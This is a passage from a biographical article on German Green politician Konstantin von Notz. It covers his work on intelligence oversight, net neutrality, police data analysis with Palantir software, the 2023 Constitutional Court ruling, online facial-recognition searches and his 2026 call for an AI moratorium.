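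Other amendments let the BfV investigate organised crime where there are signs that a group supports efforts against the constitution, and limit its cooperation with a state's intelligence office if important security interests are at risk. The provision on cooperation matters if the AfD enters a state government and gains access to shared files, and the AfD's Christian Wirth called it a "Lex AfD". The Greens forced recorded votes on two amendments of their own, but the Bundestag passed the coalition's version.

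The reform gives much of the legal oversight to the Control Council. Nina Warken, the minister in charge of the Chancellery, had also promised in September to strengthen parliamentary oversight, but there was still no concrete draft for a stronger Oversight Panel on the day of the vote, according to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Wo BND und Verfassungsschutz künftig hineinschauen dürfen* (2026).

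## Digital rights, police data analysis and artificial intelligence

Von Notz worked on internet policy for years before he joined the Oversight Panel. His first big task was to lead the Greens on the study commission "Internet and Digital Society", which the Bundestag set up in March 2010.

### The internet commission, 2010–13

A study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) is a temporary body of Bundestag members and outside experts that reports on a broad subject. This one had 17 of each, all with a vote, and had to examine how the internet was changing law, business, education and politics. The experts nominated by the Greens included Markus Beckedahl, the founder of netzpolitik.org. Members of the public could suggest text for the reports through a platform developed by Liquid Democracy, the association where von Notz was a trustee.

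The sharpest dispute was over net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all data equally, whoever sends it. Without it, an operator could charge a video service for faster delivery or slow down a rival's internet calls. The governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats wanted to rely mainly on competition and transparency to prevent this, while the opposition parties, including the Greens, wanted a legal guarantee. The governing parties had nominated slightly more than half of the commission's members, but experts could vote as they liked, and in October 2011 neither side's recommendation won a majority. The European Union settled much of the question in 2015 with a regulation that requires operators to treat traffic equally, with some exceptions.

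The Greens wanted products to protect privacy by default, which EU law has required since 2018. Von Notz represented both demands as the Greens' spokesman, but other parties shared them, so the later EU rules are not evidence of his personal influence.

In August 2015 the friends' association of the Protestant Academy of Baden gave von Notz the Bad Herrenalb Academy Award for his work on digital civil rights. According to Deutsche Telekom, the occasion for the award was a 2014 address at the University of Freiburg entitled "Will machines change our conception of humankind?" Von Notz was probably the speaker, since he received the award. But the company's profile does not name the speaker or summarise the argument, and the title alone is weak evidence of his views on artificial intelligence at the time.

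### What police data analysis does

Police forces keep information in many separate systems, such as case files, wanted lists, phone records from earlier investigations and the contents of seized phones. To find out whether two suspects know each other, an officer may have to search each system and compare the results by hand. Automated data analysis joins these systems and searches them for links between people, places and events. For example, an officer could enter a phone number and see its owner, the cars in which police have stopped that person, the other people in those cars and any addresses they share.

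The best-known product is Gotham, made by the US company Palantir. Hesse calls its version HessenData, North Rhine-Westphalia DAR and Bavaria VeRA. According to a Bundestag paper, these systems can draw on intercepted communications, official registers, social networks and lists of all phones that were connected to a particular mobile mast.

Much of this information concerns people who are not suspects. *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, a guide by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), gives the example of someone who is in a police file only because they witnessed an accident. The GFF also warns that the software carries over errors from the underlying files, and that people whom the police already stop more often may come up in more searches. They would not know this because the police do the analysis in secret.

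### The 2023 judgment

The GFF and other organisations challenged the rules in Hesse and Hamburg. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that both violated the right to decide about one's own data. Although the police had usually collected the data lawfully, the court held that combining and searching it was a separate intrusion, because the analysis could reveal things about a person that no single file contained.

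The severity of this intrusion depends on the kind and amount of data and on the method. An open-ended search for patterns in data on large numbers of uninvolved people, especially one that uses AI, is much more serious than a search for one name in a few police databases. The court allowed such far-reaching analysis only to counter a specific threat to particularly important interests, such as human life or national security. Lawmakers can set a lower threshold if they restrict the analysis in the law itself, for example by excluding some kinds of data or ruling out complex methods.

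The laws in Hesse and Hamburg let the police analyse almost any data at an early stage, to prevent crimes before there was a specific danger, and left it unclear which sources they could use. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down Hamburg's rule with immediate effect but gave Hesse, which was already using its system, time to write a new law.

The judgment did not ban Gotham or any other product. The GFF considers Hesse's new law inadequate and has challenged it, along with Bavaria's, and both cases are pending. In February 2026 the court declined to hear the GFF's complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia, which had extensively changed its law a few months earlier, and the police there may still use Gotham.

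The judgment was also awkward for von Notz's party, because the Greens were governing with the CDU in Hesse and with the Social Democrats in Hamburg when the state parliaments passed the laws.

### The dispute over Palantir

In 2023, the federal interior ministry under Nancy Faeser decided not to adopt Bundes-VeRA, a version of the Bavarian system for the federal police forces. The CDU/CSU wanted to reverse that decision and got the chance to do so when Alexander Dobrindt took over the ministry in May 2025.

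Dobrindt did not rule out using Palantir's software. In June von Notz responded that Dobrindt was "in höchstem Maße unglaubwürdig" (extremely lacking in credibility), according to *Schlagwort: Konstantin von Notz*, netzpolitik.org's index of its articles about him. Von Notz called police data analysis extremely sensitive under constitutional law and demanded that the minister respect the Bundestag's decisions. He also accused Dobrindt of praising digital sovereignty, meaning independence from foreign technology companies, only in *Sonntagsreden*, fine speeches with no consequences. The new coalition's agreement had promised to dismantle digital dependencies, according to Palantir coverage by DW, Germany's international broadcaster.

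A few weeks later he went further and accused Dobrindt of acting like a "lobbyist" for the company. *Germany Reviews Palantir's Surveillance Software Use*, osna.fm's summary of a report by the magazine *Stern*, also quotes the ministry as saying its review was still open. Dobrindt was clearly interested in such software, but that does not show he was promoting Palantir's interests.

The change of government in Washington had made von Notz's objection to a US supplier more pressing. According to IamExpat's *Palantir*, he said nationwide use of the software was "out of the question", especially given the US government's conduct. The same article points out that a coalition of Greens and CDU had just approved the software in Baden-Württemberg, so von Notz was opposing a policy that his own party had accepted in a state it led. The state's interior ministry had signed a contract before any law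 allowed the police to use the software, which left the Greens there to choose between passing such a law and paying for software that nobody could use.

In opposition, he also had little power to stop a federal purchase, though the Social Democrats had more. CDU-led states had pressed for nationwide use at a conference of interior ministers, but the plan stalled because of SPD resistance, osna.fm reported. Like von Notz, the SPD member of the Bundestag Johannes Schätzl objected to Palantir's links with US intelligence agencies.

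#### The government's case

Supporters say the police must keep up with criminals who use digital tools. Jens Spahn, who leads the CDU/CSU group, argued that facial recognition, AI and a product like Palantir's would greatly help the police within the limits of the law. Dobrindt said that automated analysis would make investigations "faster, sharper, and more structured" and reveal criminal networks earlier, according to osna.fm's *Using Big Data and Biometrics to Tackle Serious Crime*.

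This is plausible when the relevant facts are scattered across several databases, particularly if an attack may be imminent and officers have only hours to find a suspect's contacts. It is harder to say how often the software is decisive. In a March 2026 reply to an interpellation from the AfD, the federal government said it had no independent studies of the benefits of Palantir's software and had not compared its performance with that of existing police systems (*Zum möglichen Einsatz der Software der Firma Palantir bei der Bundespolizei*, 2026).

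The government also said in its reply that it had not decided to buy any particular product, and denied that the interior ministry had come out in favour of Palantir. The federal government and the states had instead agreed to combine separate modules under P20, their joint programme for modernising police IT. Any later tender would describe what the software had to do without naming a product. But the government was not developing a complete system itself and would not discuss details of its market research, so the reply did not rule out Palantir as a supplier.

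A modular system could meet von Notz's objection to dependence on a US company if the modules came from elsewhere. His constitutional objection would remain, because a European program that searched the same data about uninvolved people would intrude on their rights just as much. The government says its draft laws follow the 2023 judgment and limit the analysis to terrorism, other dangers to important interests and serious crime. The Constitutional Court may eventually have to decide whether they do.

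### Searching the internet for faces

In June 2025, Dobrindt's ministry drafted a package of police powers that covers automated data analysis and face searches. The Federal Criminal Police Office and the federal police would be allowed to compare a photograph of a wanted person with faces on the internet, and the migration authorities could use the same kind of search to identify asylum seekers. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2025), the German association of computer scientists, opposed the drafts and said the face search would be possible without specific grounds.

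To recognise a face, software converts it into a set of numbers and looks for other pictures with similar numbers. Downloading and converting every picture on the internet for each search is impractical, so such services build a database in advance. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, described the plan as a gigantic database of everyone's faces, including people in the background of a party photo. In Humanistische Union's *Zivilgesellschaft kritisiert Unsicherheitspaket 2.0*, a collection of critical statements, he said EU law prohibits it for this reason. The EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The legal question is whether the police could search for a face without such a database, or use one that somebody else has built.

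heise online's *Massive criticism of Dobrindt's new edition of the "security package"* reports that D64, a digital-policy association close to the governing SPD, signed an open letter against the package with the Chaos Computer Club, Amnesty International and others.

The ministries revised the plans, and by spring 2026 the interior ministry had produced two drafts and the justice ministry a third, which would add similar powers to the code of criminal procedure. AlgorithmWatch's *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“* (Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) called on the government to withdraw the drafts and ban biometric mass recognition by public and private bodies.

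Von Notz made his clearest objection to this kind of search during the debate on the intelligence reform in November 2026, when he criticised the BfV's new power to compare faces online without meaningful thresholds. His objection is compatible with allowing the search in sufficiently serious cases, whereas AlgorithmWatch wants a ban.

While in government, his party had already accepted a narrower power. After a knife attack in Solingen in August 2024, the traffic-light coalition proposed a security package that included biometric searches of the internet. It tightened the conditions for these searches after protests from experts and its own members, and the Bundestag passed the package that October with Green votes. Netzpolitik.org published a photo "obituary" for the Greens and the Free Democrats as civil-rights parties. The Bundesrat then stopped the law containing the biometric powers,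 in part because CDU-led states thought it too weak. The Greens' earlier support makes it harder for them to reject Dobrindt's plans on principle, though they can still object that his version goes further.

The last documented step is from June 2026, when the bill on criminal procedure still had to pass the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. Biometric Update's *Germany moves to allow police facial recognition searches of online images* reports that the Bundesrat found a practical flaw in the bill. Investigators could analyse only data that the police had already combined on an analysis platform, so the new power would be useless in states whose police have no legal basis for such a platform.

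### Where he wants the state to do more

Von Notz wants to restrict the security authorities in some areas but supports stronger state action in others. As chair of the Oversight Panel, he repeatedly warned about Russian espionage and disinformation and called for a firmer response. He has also criticised the government for leaving responsibilities for cybersecurity unclear, and wants a stronger Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which protects government networks and warns the public about vulnerabilities.

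Von Notz criticised an interior ministry bill on cybersecurity after becoming vice-chair of the panel. He told the *Rheinische Post* that the bill did not make clear which agency would do what, or with which powers, according to osna.fm's *Green Criticizes Government's Cybersecurity Draft for Lack of Clarity and Oversight*. He also asked who would take legal and political responsibility if Germany attacked a hostile server without being certain where the original attack had come from. Attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so a counterattack could disable the server of an uninvolved company or hospital in a third country.

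Von Notz called for a constitutional amendment to strengthen the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The states are responsible for much of their own cybersecurity, so the BSI needs a constitutional basis to take on a larger permanent role there. The amendment would give the federal government more power, but it is easy to reconcile with his criticism of surveillance. The BSI's job is mainly to close security gaps, while police and intelligence services can have an interest in keeping some open so that they can get into a suspect's phone.

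### A moratorium on new AI applications

In September 2026 von Notz called for a moratorium on new AI applications and urged politicians to act quickly, citing warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, according to the 14 September news report *Von Notz fordert Moratorium für neue KI-Anwendungen* (2026). This position was much broader than his objections to police software, which had concerned what the state might do with AI rather than the risk of the technology itself.

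The word "applications" usually refers to products and services built on AI models. Most warnings of extinction concern the development of more capable models, which a company can train and use internally without releasing a new application. A moratorium on applications alone would therefore miss much of the danger and stop many harmless products. If von Notz also meant the models, his demand was close to the international calls for a pause in AI development, which Germany could not bring about alone.

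Eleven days later, the Bundestag debated AI regulation at the Green group's request. Speakers from several other groups thanked the Greens for raising the subject, according to a picture caption in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). The debate also covered whether developers in Germany had enough freedom, a concern that weighs against a moratorium.

The party as a whole has since put more emphasis on building up European AI. Rhein-Zeitung's *Grüne wollen KI-Debatte anführen* (2026) reported that the party, at its congress in Berlin in December 2026, wanted to shape the technology's development in Europe rather than slow it down. The party wants the EU to put 100 billion euros into AI infrastructure, and members who asked for ecological conditions did not get them (Schulze, *Grüne wollen europäischen Ausbau von künstlicher Intelligenz*, 2026). Europe could build data centres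 while holding back new applications, and its own infrastructure would reduce the dependence on US companies that von Notz criticises. But a party that does not want to slow AI development is unlikely to campaign for the moratorium he called for in September.
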